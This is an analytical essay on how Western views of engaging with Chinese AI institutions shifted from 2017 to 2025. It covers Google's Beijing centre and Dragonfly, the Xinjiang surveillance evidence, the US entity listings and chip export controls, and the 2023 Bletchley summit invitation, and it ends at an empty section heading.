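# How Western views on AI engagement with China shifted from 2017 to 2025

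## 2017 to 2018: open collaboration and the first objections

In 2017, most American and European companies and universities regarded Chinese artificial intelligence (AI) researchers as colleagues, and China as a good place to hire. By 2025, many Western governments and laboratories regarded contact with them as a security risk. "Engagement" here means any deliberate Western contact with Chinese AI institutions, from a jointly written paper to talks between governments. People who favoured one kind often opposed another.

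In 2017 most engagement took place well below the level of governments. Researchers at Western and Chinese institutions published together and met at the same conferences, and Western investors bought into Chinese start-ups. Microsoft had a laboratory in Beijing, Microsoft Research Asia. The Chinese search company Baidu had one in Silicon Valley, and Tencent, also Chinese, announced another for Seattle in May 2017, according to Vanian's *Google Plans Big AI Push in China* (2017). The founders of four leading Chinese facial-recognition companies (SenseTime, Face++, DeepGlint and Yitu) had all done research at American-run AI laboratories, according to MacroPolo's *Google China 2.0 and the Ethics of AI Engagement* (2018). Engagement kept growing in 2018, when the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) formed an alliance with SenseTime and Amazon opened a small AI institute in Shanghai.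 The institute lasted until 2025, when one of its scientists posted that Amazon was dissolving it, as TechNode's *Amazon to shut down Shanghai AI research lab amid US China tensions* (2025) reported.

### Two objections, and a simpler charge

Critics of engagement have relied on two arguments. The first, the *legitimization argument*, is that a Western body that works or negotiates with Chinese AI institutions makes the state's surveillance and censorship more respectable, even if the two exchange nothing of technical value. In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, Wang (2026) made a version of this argument about talks between governments, warning that American negotiators who mistake Beijing's priorities for those of the whole country risk reinforcing the system that silences its critics. Wang still thinks some cooperation on the dangers of AI is necessary.

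The *leakage argument* is that engagement transfers knowledge, people, chips or software that strengthen China's military, security services or AI industry. It would apply equally to a collaboration that nobody had heard of and that gave no one prestige.

Both arguments differ from the charge of direct complicity, which means selling tools to the police or otherwise helping them against particular people. MacroPolo recalled two examples. Yahoo gave the Chinese police information about a journalist's email account in 2004, and the journalist went to prison. Cisco faced years of lawsuits over marketing material that recommended its products to the Chinese government for use against Falun Gong, a banned religious movement. A company that refuses all such business still has to answer the other two arguments.

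### China's plan of July 2017

On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Within two weeks, four specialists in Chinese technology policy had translated it into English as DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). They called the plan "aspirational", and its targets fit that description. The State Council set them in three stages, each with a target size for the AI industry.

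| Year | Aim | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies lead the world | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Become the world's primary AI innovation centre | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

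Triolo and Goodrich (2018) pointed out in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* that the big Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets. This makes it harder to treat every Chinese laboratory as a product of state policy, though state policy influenced all of them once the plan came out in 2017.

For public security, the Chinese government's plan called for monitoring and early-warning systems, video analysis, biometric identification and "intelligent security and police products". The same passage covered food safety and earthquakes. The government expected AI to detect changes in the public's thinking and psychology promptly, and to play an "irreplaceable" part in keeping society stable. A separate chapter on "military-civilian integration" called for civilian laboratories and the armed forces to share AI technology with each other,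 with support for military command among the intended uses. Western critics would soon emphasise that AI is *dual-use*, meaning that it has both civilian and military or policing uses, and they could cite the Chinese government's own policy as evidence.

But the plan also invited foreign involvement. The State Council encouraged foreign AI companies and research institutes to open research centres in China. It wanted Chinese firms to cooperate with leading foreign universities and to buy or invest in companies abroad, and it wanted to attract top foreign scientists. It also promised that China would take an active part in the global governance of AI and deepen cooperation on laws and rules, including on the safety supervision of robots. A supporter of engagement could fairly cite all this as evidence that China was open to collaboration. A sceptic could answer that China was seeking help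 with its weaknesses, since the plan also listed what the country lacked, including original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. A foreign laboratory doing basic research in China would help with the first two.

### Google's laboratory in Beijing

Five months later Google announced an AI centre in China. In *Opening the Google AI China Center* (2017), Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who was then chief scientist for AI at Google's cloud business, wrote that the company wanted the best people wherever they lived, and that many of them lived in China. Chinese authors had written 43 per cent of the content of the top 100 AI journals in 2015, and teams made up largely of Chinese researchers had won the last three ImageNet contests, in which programs compete to recognise objects in photographs. The centre would do basic research, publish it, and pay for conferences and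 workshops. According to Pandaily's *Google Puts Female Scientists in Charge of New AI China Center*, Li had proposed the centre while discussing plans with the heads of Google and Google Cloud. Google also had commercial interests in China. Vanian described it as competing with Baidu for scarce engineers and promoting TensorFlow, its free AI software, among Chinese developers.

Li closed by claiming that the science of AI has no borders and neither do its benefits. The part about science fairly describes how the field worked in 2017, but it doesn't support the part about benefits, which is a hope about who will use the results. Methods that cross borders freely are as available to police forces as to hospitals.

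Fei-Fei Li returned to Stanford in the autumn of 2018, and Jia Li, who had led the centre with her, left about two months later, as TechNode (2018) reported. In a note since added to the top of Fei-Fei Li's post, Google says that it disbanded the centre two years after the launch and does no AI research in China. Google gives no reason in the note, so the closure is poor evidence for either objection.

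Shortly after the announcement, Bill Bishop, who writes the China newsletter Sinocism, asked how Google would keep the centre's research out of China's security apparatus. MacroPolo tried to answer that question in an essay on 17 January 2018, which is an early and unusually careful statement of the leakage argument. The essay focuses on leakage to the surveillance state and gives much less attention to military and economic rivalry.

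MacroPolo granted that Google could keep its products away from the police, but thought basic research was harder to contain. Most AI applications draw on the same advances in deep neural networks, the pattern-recognising programs behind the field's recent progress. An improvement that helps a program win at the board game Go can also help a camera pick out faces in a crowded station, so almost any advance in basic research is dual-use.

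Ideas would also get past any firewall Google built, because researchers change employers and publish their work. The law forbids an engineer to leave with company files, and MacroPolo mentioned the lawsuit in which Waymo, Google's self-driving affiliate, accused a former engineer of downloading 14,000 of them for Uber's benefit. But someone who has solved a fundamental problem in one laboratory can apply the core of the solution to new data in another without taking any files. Even if nobody changed jobs, AI researchers publish much of their best work, and a breakthrough in Berkeley will almost certainly end up improving some surveillance technology in Beijing.

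MacroPolo did not conclude that Google should stay away. It argued that if work with Chinese researchers speeds up AI, it also brings forward self-driving cars and new drugs, which might save hundreds of thousands of lives a year. Treating every researcher of Chinese origin as a possible conduit to the security services would, in its view, be illegal and unreasonable, since the great majority are just researchers, many with the same ethical worries as their American colleagues. It also argued that China's own experts and security agencies already had what they needed to build a comprehensive surveillance state, whatever happened at Google's centre. MacroPolo saw a "savior complex" in the American debate, an assumption that American companies must rescue Chinese citizens, when the solutions would have to come from inside China.

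Very little of the argument is specific to Beijing. The point about papers applies equally to any laboratory that publishes, including one in Zurich or Toronto, so closing Google's centre would not have addressed it. At most, it is a reason to stop publishing. The point about job moves is somewhat more local, because a laboratory in Beijing trains people who live near Chinese employers. The careers of the facial-recognition founders do include Microsoft Research Asia, but they also include MIT and Google Research. A Google laboratory may also keep able people out of surveillance companies for as long as it employs them. The remaining objection to a Beijing laboratory in particular is that people pick up unpublished know-how by working side by side. MacroPolo did not estimate how much that adds, and it is hard to see how anyone could have measured it in 2018.

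The same test raises a problem for Google's defenders. If results cross borders by themselves, patients in Beijing will benefit from research done in London and don't need a centre in China. The centre matters only if it makes research faster than it would otherwise be. In that case it speeds up face recognition as well as drug discovery, and Google cannot take credit for the drug discovery without accepting responsibility for the face recognition.

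MacroPolo also left out hardware. Governments can stop chips at the border far more easily than ideas, and the State Council itself listed high-end chips among China's weaknesses.

### Dragonfly

The larger public dispute of 2018 was about Google search in China. Google had left the Chinese search market in 2010, after announcing that it would no longer censor its results there. On 1 August 2018, The Intercept's *Google Plans to Launch Censored Search Engine in China, Leaked Documents Reveal* disclosed that the company was building a new search app for China, code-named Dragonfly. The app would block websites and search terms about human rights, democracy, religion and peaceful protest. Work had begun in the spring of 2017 and sped up after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, met a senior Chinese official in December 2017, the same month Google announced its research centre.

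Debate over Google's Dragonfly, a consumer product that few people would call AI research, became mixed with debate over AI. Google had pledged in its AI Principles, published in June 2018, not to build technologies whose purpose contravenes human rights, and its critics held it to those principles. In Europe, *Is Google selling out for access to China?* (2018), a report by the German broadcaster DW, presented online censorship and China's rise as a centre of AI as parts of one ethical dilemma.

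As many as 1,400 Google employees signed an internal letter in August, Fortune (2018) reported, complaining that they had learned of the project from the news and asking for a say in such decisions. Fourteen human rights organisations objected on 28 August in Amnesty International's *Open Letter to Google on Reported Plans to Launch a Censored Search* (2018), which called the plan "an alarming capitulation". In late November, employees published a second letter under their own names. Gizmodo's *Google Employees Demand Company Kill Censored Chinese Search Product* printed it with ten signatures at first and 407 by noon that Wednesday.

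The November letter makes two charges. The first is direct complicity, because Chinese law would oblige Google to give the authorities ready access to users' data, and people could suffer for what they had searched. The second is the legitimization argument, framed as a worry about precedent. The employees wrote that once Google had accepted China's terms, it would find it harder to deny other countries similar concessions. They added that their opposition was "not about China", and that they would object to such technology anywhere. About sixty organisations expanded on the worry about precedent in Access Now's *Open Letter* (2018), dated 11 December. They argued that many governments look to China's example, and that if an industry leader gave in, other governments would make the same demands. None of these letters raised the leakage argument, that China might get hold of Google's technology.

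Google argued that a censored service could still do good. Pichai told staff in August that the company has "a positive impact when we engage around the world" and that he saw no reason why China should be different, according to a transcript obtained by reporters and quoted by SiliconANGLE (2018). In October he said publicly that Google could answer "well over 99%" of queries in China and could give people useful information about cancer in place of the fake treatments they were finding (Meyer, 2018, *Google CEO Sundar Pichai Finally Opens Up About That Censored Search Service*). Google also played down its progress, telling the rights groups in writing that it had built an internal product to learn what search in China might look like and was not close to launching it.

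This last claim is the weakest. In July the head of search, Ben Gomes, had thanked the Dragonfly team for working on something "extremely important to the company", in a talk that The Intercept (2018) later published, and Access Now and its co-signatories quoted him as suggesting a launch in six to nine months. The argument from benefits is stronger. Chinese users already had censored search engines, and a better one might well have helped someone with cancer. But the 99 per cent figure counts queries without regard to their subject. According to press reports that the signatories cited, the prototype's blacklist included "human rights" and "student protest", and a censor can achieve its aims by blocking only queries like these. The prototype also reportedly linked searches to users' phone numbers, a risk that better medical results would not reduce. Google did not launch the app, so the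 prediction about other governments was never tested.

In early October 2018 Vice President Mike Pence also called on Google to end Dragonfly immediately, saying it would strengthen Communist Party censorship and compromise customers' privacy (Fleishman, 2018, *White House to Google*). He said this in a speech on the administration's China policy, so he was already using against China an objection that employees had been careful to apply to all governments. In July 2019 a Google vice president, Karan Bhatia, told a Senate hearing that the company had "terminated" the project (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2019, *Senator Hawley Grills Google Exec During Judiciary Committee Hearing*). Staff, rights groups and politicians had all pressed Google to end it, and it is unclear which of them mattered most.

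### Baidu joins the Partnership on AI

In the week that Pichai publicly defended Dragonfly, the Partnership on AI admitted Baidu, China's largest search company. The American-led group, whose members included Google, Apple and Facebook, drew up ethical guidelines for AI research. Reuters' *Baidu- The first Chinese firm to join U.S. artificial intelligence ethics group* (2018) noted that Baidu was the group's first Chinese member and one of four companies that the Chinese government had named as national AI champions.

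In a statement, Terah Lyons, the executive director of the Partnership on AI, defended the group's decision to admit Baidu. Lyons said so much AI work went on in China that any conversation about AI's future without China was "an incomplete conversation". Baidu's president, Ya-Qin Zhang, said the company wanted to share its views and learn from its peers, and that safety, fairness and transparency should be considered from the start of a project. Baidu's staff would join working groups, including one on AI in settings where failures can kill people.

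Baidu's membership was nearly the opposite form of engagement from Google's laboratory. Discussions of ethical guidelines reveal little that a rival could use, so the leakage argument barely applies. The legitimization argument has some force. Baidu ran its search engine under the censorship law that would have applied to Dragonfly, and membership placed it alongside respected companies in a body meant to protect human rights. Neither Lyons nor Zhang mentioned censorship or surveillance in the announcement. Still, guidelines written without anyone from China would have had little chance of influencing what Chinese companies built, and a group that excluded companies involved in censorship could not have admitted any Chinese search engine.

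Baidu left the Partnership in 2020, before the experiment had settled much. *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties* (Knight, 2020) reported that the company cited the cost of membership and its weaker finances. Knight's figures make that hard to accept as the full explanation. The Partnership expected revenue of $8.1 million and had 23 corporate members, which suggests dues of a few hundred thousand dollars each, while Baidu's revenue in 2019 was $15.4 billion. Baidu said it was discussing a renewal, and Lyons said the company hoped to return in 2021. Paul Triolo, by then at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told Knight that China and AI had become "a hot potato" after Baidu joined. No other Chinese company had joined after Baidu.

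## 2019 to 2022: from the Xinjiang blacklist to the chip controls

In 2018 critics of engagement had mostly argued about what Chinese authorities might do with better AI, but in 2019 they could point to what police were already doing in Xinjiang, in China's north-west. About 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live in the region, and by credible estimates the authorities were holding up to a million people there in political education camps.

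### Evidence from Xinjiang

*China's Algorithms of Repression*, published by Human Rights Watch in May 2019, gave the most detailed account of the surveillance. The organisation had obtained a phone app that officials used to communicate with the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police system that gathers data on everyone in the region and flags people for investigation. Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse-engineered the app.

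The app prompted officers to record details as small as the colour of a person's car and their height to the centimetre. It marked 51 network tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp. Using more electricity than normal or having a relative with a new phone number could start an investigation. Equipment at some checkpoints identified people by their faces, identity cards or phones, and the code gave officers three possible responses: collect information, hold the person for questioning, or arrest them immediately. Much of the behaviour it flagged had no clear link to terrorism, and much of it was legal in China.

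Human Rights Watch had no password and did not connect to the system's servers, so the code shows what the police wanted officers to do but not how often they did it. Interviews with former residents provide some evidence of what happened in practice. One man, released from detention because he was innocent, set off an alarm at the entrance to a shopping mall about a week later, and the police advised him to keep away from public places.

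The app mostly kept records and matched databases. Face recognition at the checkpoints is the clearest use of AI in the account. The app's developer was a subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned military contractor, rather than one of the start-ups that Western universities and investors knew.

The original version named one of those start-ups, Megvii, and said the app used its Face++ face recognition to check people against their identity photographs. Megvii denied any relationship with the system, and later in May it told Human Rights Watch that nobody had actively used the Face++ account in the code. Human Rights Watch confirmed that this code, which was in the log-in function, did not work. It published a correction and stopped highlighting Face++ in its recommendations. The other findings stand, but they are not evidence against Megvii.

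SenseTime had other links to Xinjiang. In February 2019 a Dutch security researcher, Victor Gevers, revealed that SenseNets had left unprotected a database recording the locations and ethnicity of more than 2.6 million people in the region. *Banned, But Not Broken* (Hawkins, 2020) reports that SenseTime owned 49 per cent of SenseNets until 2018. SenseTime had also left a joint venture with a firm that supplied data analysis and surveillance to the Xinjiang police. The company insisted that nobody had used its technology in Xinjiang. Yet its chief executive, Xu Li, had told Bloomberg in September 2019 that Chinese police forces used the technology after buying it through third parties. These indirect sales left SenseTime poorly placed to give such an assurance.

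### Microsoft's papers with a military university

Evidence of this kind changed how people saw ordinary academic work. In April 2019, Hong Kong Free Press (2019) published an Agence France-Presse report on Microsoft Research Asia, Microsoft's Beijing laboratory. Over the previous year, its researchers had written at least three papers with scholars from the National University of Defence Technology, which answers to China's Central Military Commission. The papers' subjects included face analysis and machine reading, which allows computers to parse online text.

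Helena Legarda of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research centre, said the methods "could very well be contributing" to the crackdown in Xinjiang, and that such dual-use technology could also help modernise the Chinese army. Microsoft replied that its staff did fundamental research with leading scholars around the world, complied with American and local law, and published the results so that everyone could benefit. Two academics partly supported Microsoft. Andy Chun of City University of Hong Kong said anyone in the world could learn from the papers how to reproduce the work. Yu Zhou of Vassar College said the laboratory tended towards long-term research with no immediate application. Zhou thought the worries were valid, but asked how anyone in AI was supposed to avoid China when Chinese researchers had contributed so much.

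Microsoft's reply is convincing about the papers themselves, because the Chinese military gained no private access to results that anyone could download, and Legarda did not identify a police or military system that used them. It is less convincing about what the military university's researchers may have learned by working with some of the best people in the field. MacroPolo had raised the same problem about Google's centre in 2018, but the eventual beneficiary there was unknown, while Microsoft's partner was openly military. Microsoft Research Asia later stopped recruiting interns from a group of Chinese universities with close defence ties, as ChinAI's *Microsoft Research Asia Stops Recruiting Interns from Chinese Universities on the Entity List* reported. That measure addresses the stronger part of the complaint, because it limits who trains at the laboratory without restricting what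 the laboratory publishes.

### The listings of October 2019

In October 2019, the US government acted on the Xinjiang evidence through the Commerce Department's Entity List. Nobody may send US-controlled goods, software or technology to a listed organisation without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019), which took effect on 9 October, added 28 Chinese bodies. Twenty were police organisations in Xinjiang: the regional public security bureau, eighteen local bureaus and a police college. The other eight were companies. SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu were known for face recognition, iFlytek for voice recognition, and Hikvision and Dahua for cameras. The remaining two were Xiamen Meiya Pico and Yixin.

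The law allows a listing on grounds of national security or foreign policy, and the Bureau chose foreign policy. It found that all 28 had been "implicated in human rights violations and abuses" against Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities. In its view, the police bodies were engaging in the abuses and the companies were enabling them. The standard of proof is modest. A committee of officials from several departments needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that a body is involved or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. The committee can add a name by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. The published rule contains no evidence about any individual company, so it is hard to judge whether the committee had any basis for listing Megvii beyond the code that Human Rights Watch had just withdrawn as evidence.

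The listing restricted exports to the companies, though some news reports described it as a ban on doing business with them. Exporters needed a licence for every item covered by US export regulations, and the Bureau would presume against granting one, except for a few categories such as certain protective and medical products. Americans could still invest in SenseTime and buy its products, as Hawkins noted. They could also publish research that SenseTime's engineers would read, because US export regulations do not cover published work. Matt Sheehan, who studies technology ties between the two countries, told Hawkins that the United States had no clear mechanism for blocking the exchange of ideas, and that people disagreed about whether it should have one.

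Even the ban on hardware did not completely cut off the supply of American chips. Paul Triolo, a China technology analyst, believed that some listed companies were buying them from unofficial resellers and that others had stockpiled them beforehand. Suppliers could also argue that a chip made in Taiwan had less than 25 per cent American content by value, which would put it outside the rules. SenseTime's revenue grew to about $750 million in 2019, though more slowly than before. In May 2020 Qualcomm, Fidelity and two other large American investors still appeared among its shareholders. Otkur Arslan, a Uyghur activist in the Netherlands, called the sanctions "symbolic at best", while the Uyghur Human Rights Project in Washington called them the most concrete response to the crisis so far.

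The companies protested. Megvii said there were "no grounds" for its inclusion, and that Xinjiang had supplied about 1 per cent of its revenue in 2018 and none in the first half of 2019, according to *3 of China's Leading A.I. Firms Land on U.S.'s Latest Blacklist* (Elegant, 2019). SenseTime and Yitu also issued statements. The Chinese government denied repressing minorities and described the camps as vocational training centres. Many in China doubted the American motive, since the listings came days before trade talks. Sheehan summed up the Chinese view as a suspicion that Washington was undercutting leading companies "with a gesture to human rights". The Commerce Department said the timing was unrelated to the talks.

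That suspicion was reasonable, though the stated reason could still be true. Analysts saw the human rights justification as a new use for a list that had mainly served to keep weapons technology from adversaries. The list suited the leakage argument because it controls what leaves American companies. A government chiefly worried about legitimization would have started with partnerships, donations and conference invitations. The listing prohibited none of these and left decisions about them to the institutions.

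### What MIT did

MIT had agreements with two of the eight companies, and it treated them differently.

SenseTime's founder, Tang Xiao'ou, earned his doctorate at MIT. The February 2018 alliance between MIT and SenseTime paid for 27 research projects involving about 50 academics. MIT's disclosures to the government show that it received $8.5 million in 2018 through a foundation in Hong Kong, and SenseTime gave more in 2019. Legally, the money was a gift. MIT's staff proposed and chose the projects, MIT owned any intellectual property, and the researchers could publish everything.

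The iFlytek agreement, announced in June 2018, was a five-year research partnership with MIT's computer science laboratory. According to MIT CSAIL's *CSAIL launches five-year research partnership with iFlyTek*, the company's researchers would work with the laboratory on computer vision, speech-to-text systems and other projects. Critics worried about iFlytek because software that recognises individual voices can pick a wanted person out of recorded phone calls. In June 2019 reporters looked into several American universities with iFlytek links. They found no evidence that the universities had directly helped create the company's technology, or that anyone had intended the work for Xinjiang (Taipei Times, 2019).

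MIT had already cut ties with the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE in April 2019 and tightened its checks on projects involving China, Russia and Saudi Arabia. After the October listings, it promised to review every relationship with a listed organisation and "modify any interactions, as necessary", according to Caixin Global's *Chinese AI Project Is Under Review at MIT After U.S. Blacklists Company*. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology chief, travelled to Boston that November to warn against doing business with companies linked to abuses.

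MIT ended the iFlytek agreement in February 2020, more than three years early. The news broke in April, when The Washington Times (2020) reported that Kratsios had thanked the university for "standing up for American values". Maria Zuber, MIT's vice president for research, said the university took both human rights and security threats from China seriously. Some students and staff had also opposed the partnership.

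MIT told Hawkins in May 2020 that it would not return SenseTime's donations. In December 2021 the US Treasury barred Americans from investing in SenseTime because the company had developed programs that could identify a person's ethnicity, with a particular focus on Uyghurs. MIT reviewed the gift again and decided to keep it, but put the unallocated part on hold and stopped inviting new proposals, a spokeswoman said in The College Fix's *MIT keeps donation from company that helps surveil Uyghurs in China*. She added that MIT had no sponsored research with the company.

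The Bureau had listed both companies on the same day and for the same reason, so human rights alone can't explain why MIT treated them differently. The form of the deals may explain it. iFlytek's people were to work alongside MIT's and could have picked up unpublished know-how, whereas SenseTime's gift gave it access only to research it could read in journals. The gift therefore carried less risk of leakage, but it arguably did more to legitimize the company. SenseTime's founder had appeared on stage at MIT as a featured innovator, and a professor had called the company a "great example" of how scientific methods can affect the real world. MIT's choices are thus easier to reconcile with worry about leakage than about legitimization, although MIT never explained them in these terms and other differences between the two contracts may have mattered.

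### Europe and public opinion

European governments were also changing how they described China. In March 2019 a strategy paper from the European Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief called China a partner for cooperation, an economic competitor and a "systemic rival" promoting other models of government. The paper covered trade, investment and human rights, and AI was a small part of it. It did not commit any member state to ending research with Chinese laboratories.

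Public opinion moved in the same direction. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, regularly asks people whether they view China favourably or unfavourably. In the United States, the unfavourable share was 47 per cent in both 2017 and 2018, then rose to 60 per cent in 2019, 73 per cent in the summer of 2020 and 82 per cent in 2022. It peaked at 83 per cent in 2023 and fell to 77 per cent by 2025. Between 2019 and 2020, the unfavourable share rose from 55 to 74 per cent in Britain and from 56 to 71 per cent in Germany.

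These figures measure opinion of China, not of working with Chinese AI researchers, and someone who dislikes the Chinese government may hold any view on such work. The figures also do not show why opinions changed. Pew carried out its 2019 American survey before the October listings, and the sharp rise in Europe came in the first year of the pandemic. The figures do suggest that by 2022 an American politician risked few votes by restricting trade with China.

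### From a list of names to a whole country

On 16 September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, set out a new aim for *export controls*, the legal limits on selling or transferring specified goods and technology abroad. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022), he said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", under which staying a couple of generations ahead was enough. He said this was no longer sufficient for foundational technologies such as advanced chips, and that America had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". He pointed to the sanctions on Russia, which he said had forced it to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment, as proof that controls could wear down an adversary over time.

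Sullivan's position extends the leakage argument well beyond the particular harmful uses that had worried MacroPolo and Legarda, such as cameras that recognise faces in a crowd. If the aim is the largest possible lead, any sale that helps China catch up does harm, even if the buyer is a hospital. But Sullivan did not apply this to people. In the same speech he said he wanted top foreign scientists to come to the United States and stay, and he called the country's power to attract them its "superpower". On that view, a Chinese researcher who moves to California adds to the American lead.

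The controls followed three weeks later, on 7 October. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to send advanced AI chips to anyone in China, and the government would refuse most applications. The rule also restricted chip-making equipment and the help Americans could give advanced Chinese chip factories.

The Bureau also cited human rights, but after its military reasons and more briefly. It first discussed faster military decisions, autonomous weapons systems, and the design of nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, then added that China was using advanced AI surveillance tools on its citizens "without regard for basic human rights". It also listed the promotion of human rights among the interests that officials would weigh when considering a licence. However, the test for whether a licence was required took no account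 of surveillance. In 2019 the Bureau had singled out bodies that it connected with abuses in Xinjiang, but now a children's hospital in Shanghai needed the same licence as the police in Urumqi.

The Bureau said it could no longer confidently tell such buyers apart. China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which encourages civilian companies and the armed forces to share technology, made it harder to know which items would end up in weapons. Resellers had also supplied listed companies since 2019, which is further evidence that buyers were hard to tell apart. The controls harm the many Chinese buyers with no connection to the army or the police.

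Most research contact stayed legal. The new chip licence requirement did not cover "deemed exports", which are releases of controlled technology to foreign nationals inside the United States, and scientists could still publish with Chinese colleagues.

### The A100 and the A800

The Bureau required a licence only for chips that reached both of two thresholds. The first was a computing score of 4,800, which is the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Multiplying by length keeps the score roughly the same whichever length is used, because a chip can usually do about twice as many operations on numbers half as long. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. This speed matters because developers train large AI models on many chips at once, and the chips must constantly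 share results.

Nvidia's data sheet for the A100, then a leading AI processor, lists 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying the rate in trillions by the number of bits gives 4,992 in both cases. The data sheet also lists rates twice as high for calculations that skip zeros, but the Bureau did not count those. The link runs at 600 gigabytes per second. The A100 therefore exceeded one threshold by 4 per cent and exactly met the other.

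Nvidia kept the computing power and slowed the link.

| | Threshold, October 2022 | A100 | A800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing score | 4,800 or more | 4,992 | 4,992 |
| Link speed (gigabytes per second) | 600 or more | 600 | 400 |
| Licence needed for China | If the chip reaches both | Yes | No |

The new chip, the A800, went into production in the third quarter of 2022, according to Euronews (2022). The Bureau had not yet published the rule, but the government had already restricted sales of particular AI chips through orders to individual companies. Nvidia said the A800 met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. The rule also covered chips that a user could reprogram to reach the limit of 600. Nvidia had told investors that about $400 million in quarterly sales to China was at stake. It also made a similar version of the H100, the A100's faster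 successor. A buyer who linked large numbers of A800s would lose some speed in training, but each chip calculated as fast as the banned A100.

The government responded a year later. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's revised rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), dropped the link-speed test, so the A800's score of 4,992 was enough on its own to require a licence. The rule also introduced "performance density", the computing score divided by the area of the chip, to cover smaller processors that a buyer could combine in large numbers. A chip scoring between 2,400 and 4,800 now came under control if its density was at least 1.6, and one scoring as little as 1,600 if its density was at least 3.2. The Bureau's reason, quoted by Export Compliance Daily, was that chips below the old limits were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications".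 Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20, to fit under the new limits.

### Would controls speed up Chinese chips?

The main practical objection to the 2022 rule had already come up after the 2019 listings, when Hawkins reported the concern that cutting off American chips would push China to develop its own faster. Sheehan said at the time that he "wouldn't bet against" good-enough replacements in the medium to long term. Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington think tank, warned that the United States could also lose sight of what China could do.

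The objection is stronger against a rule that covers a whole country. A few listed companies could manage with stockpiles and resellers, but once every Chinese AI developer risks losing its supplier, a domestic chipmaker has a guaranteed market. The A800 had weakened that effect for a year, because Chinese companies that could still buy from Nvidia had less reason to accept a worse local product.

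Supporters of the controls had two answers. First, China was already trying to replace foreign chips, which the State Council had named as a weakness in 2017, so the controls could at most speed up an existing effort. Second, the Bureau had restricted chipmaking equipment as well as chips. Chinese-owned factories making logic chips at 14 or 16 nanometres or below, roughly the standard of the mid-2010s, would now be refused American equipment by default. Without it, they could make only limited use of a guaranteed market. How long that constraint lasts depends on how quickly Chinese firms learn to build the equipment themselves. Sheehan and Sullivan could both be right, because Sheehan was talking about the medium to long term and Sullivan about the size of the lead in the meantime.

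## 2023 to 2024: summits and talks on AI safety

In May 2023, less than eight months after the United States restricted chip sales to China, hundreds of AI experts signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Warnings like this gave engagement a new justification. Google and Microsoft had defended their work in China by citing benefits such as faster research and better products. Supporters of talks on *AI safety*, meaning work to prevent serious harm from AI through misuse, accident or loss of human control, instead cited the dangers of AI. For example, if a terrorist uses a Chinese model to design a virus, it could spread to other countries, so Western governments have reason to care how Chinese developers test their models.

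This argument supports a narrower kind of engagement than Google's. It justifies safety talks between governments and scientists, but not a company opening a laboratory in Beijing or selling chips there. Chinese AI could hurt people in Britain, so China's conduct matters to Britain, but it does not follow that a summit can change that conduct.

### The invitation to Bletchley Park

Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, planned the first international summit on AI safety for the autumn of 2023. His office at first said only that it was inviting "like-minded" countries, which suggested that it would leave China out. Two senior MPs from his Conservative Party objected, as Devlin (2023) reported in *Invite China to your AI summit, senior Tory MPs tell Rishi Sunak*. Tobias Ellwood, who chaired the defence committee, said that AI, like nuclear power, needed strict international rules, and that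 these would fail without everyone's support from the start. Alicia Kearns, who chaired the foreign affairs committee, wanted to agree global standards and also to learn more about China's AI capabilities. She recognised that Western governments can learn from these meetings too, which proponents of the leakage argument tend to omit.

The government confirmed China's invitation in September, despite a row over the arrest of a parliamentary researcher under the Official Secrets Act, The Independent reported. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, said Britain could not protect the public from AI if it excluded one of the leading AI nations. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, had already told a newspaper that engaging with China "only makes us look weak", according to HuffPost UK.

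The best-known objection came from Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, less than a week before the summit. In a letter quoted at length in City A.M.'s *'No reasonable person' can expect China to play by AI rules*, she asked Sunak to withdraw China's invitation. She was "deeply disturbed" that Britain would welcome representatives of a state that had used technology to oppress millions of people and that saw AI as "a means of state control". Her complaint about whom Britain would receive as a guest is close to the legitimization argument. She also recalled the government's decision to remove Huawei equipment from Britain's 5G networks, but the comparison is weak because a conference delegate does not have a supplier's access to a phone network. Finally, she wrote that China had a "cavalier attitude to international law" and that no reasonable person would expect it to keep to anything agreed at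 the summit.

Bob Seely, a Conservative MP who usually wanted a tougher policy on China, came closest to making the leakage argument, that China would take British technology. Truss did not make that claim. *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023) quotes Seely as saying that China might "see what everyone is up to, and then do their own thing". He still supported the invitation because he did not want to shut China out before the conversation had begun.

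Sunak had already answered critics of the invitation in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), given on 26 October, earlier on the day that Truss's letter became public. He said that AI "does not respect borders" and that a serious strategy had to at least try to engage every leading AI power. He called the invitation the right thing to do, though not the easy one, and did not defend the Chinese state's record. His argument answers the complaint about respectability only if the talks achieve something, and they would not if China broke any agreement, so Truss's practical point mattered most.

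### What China signed

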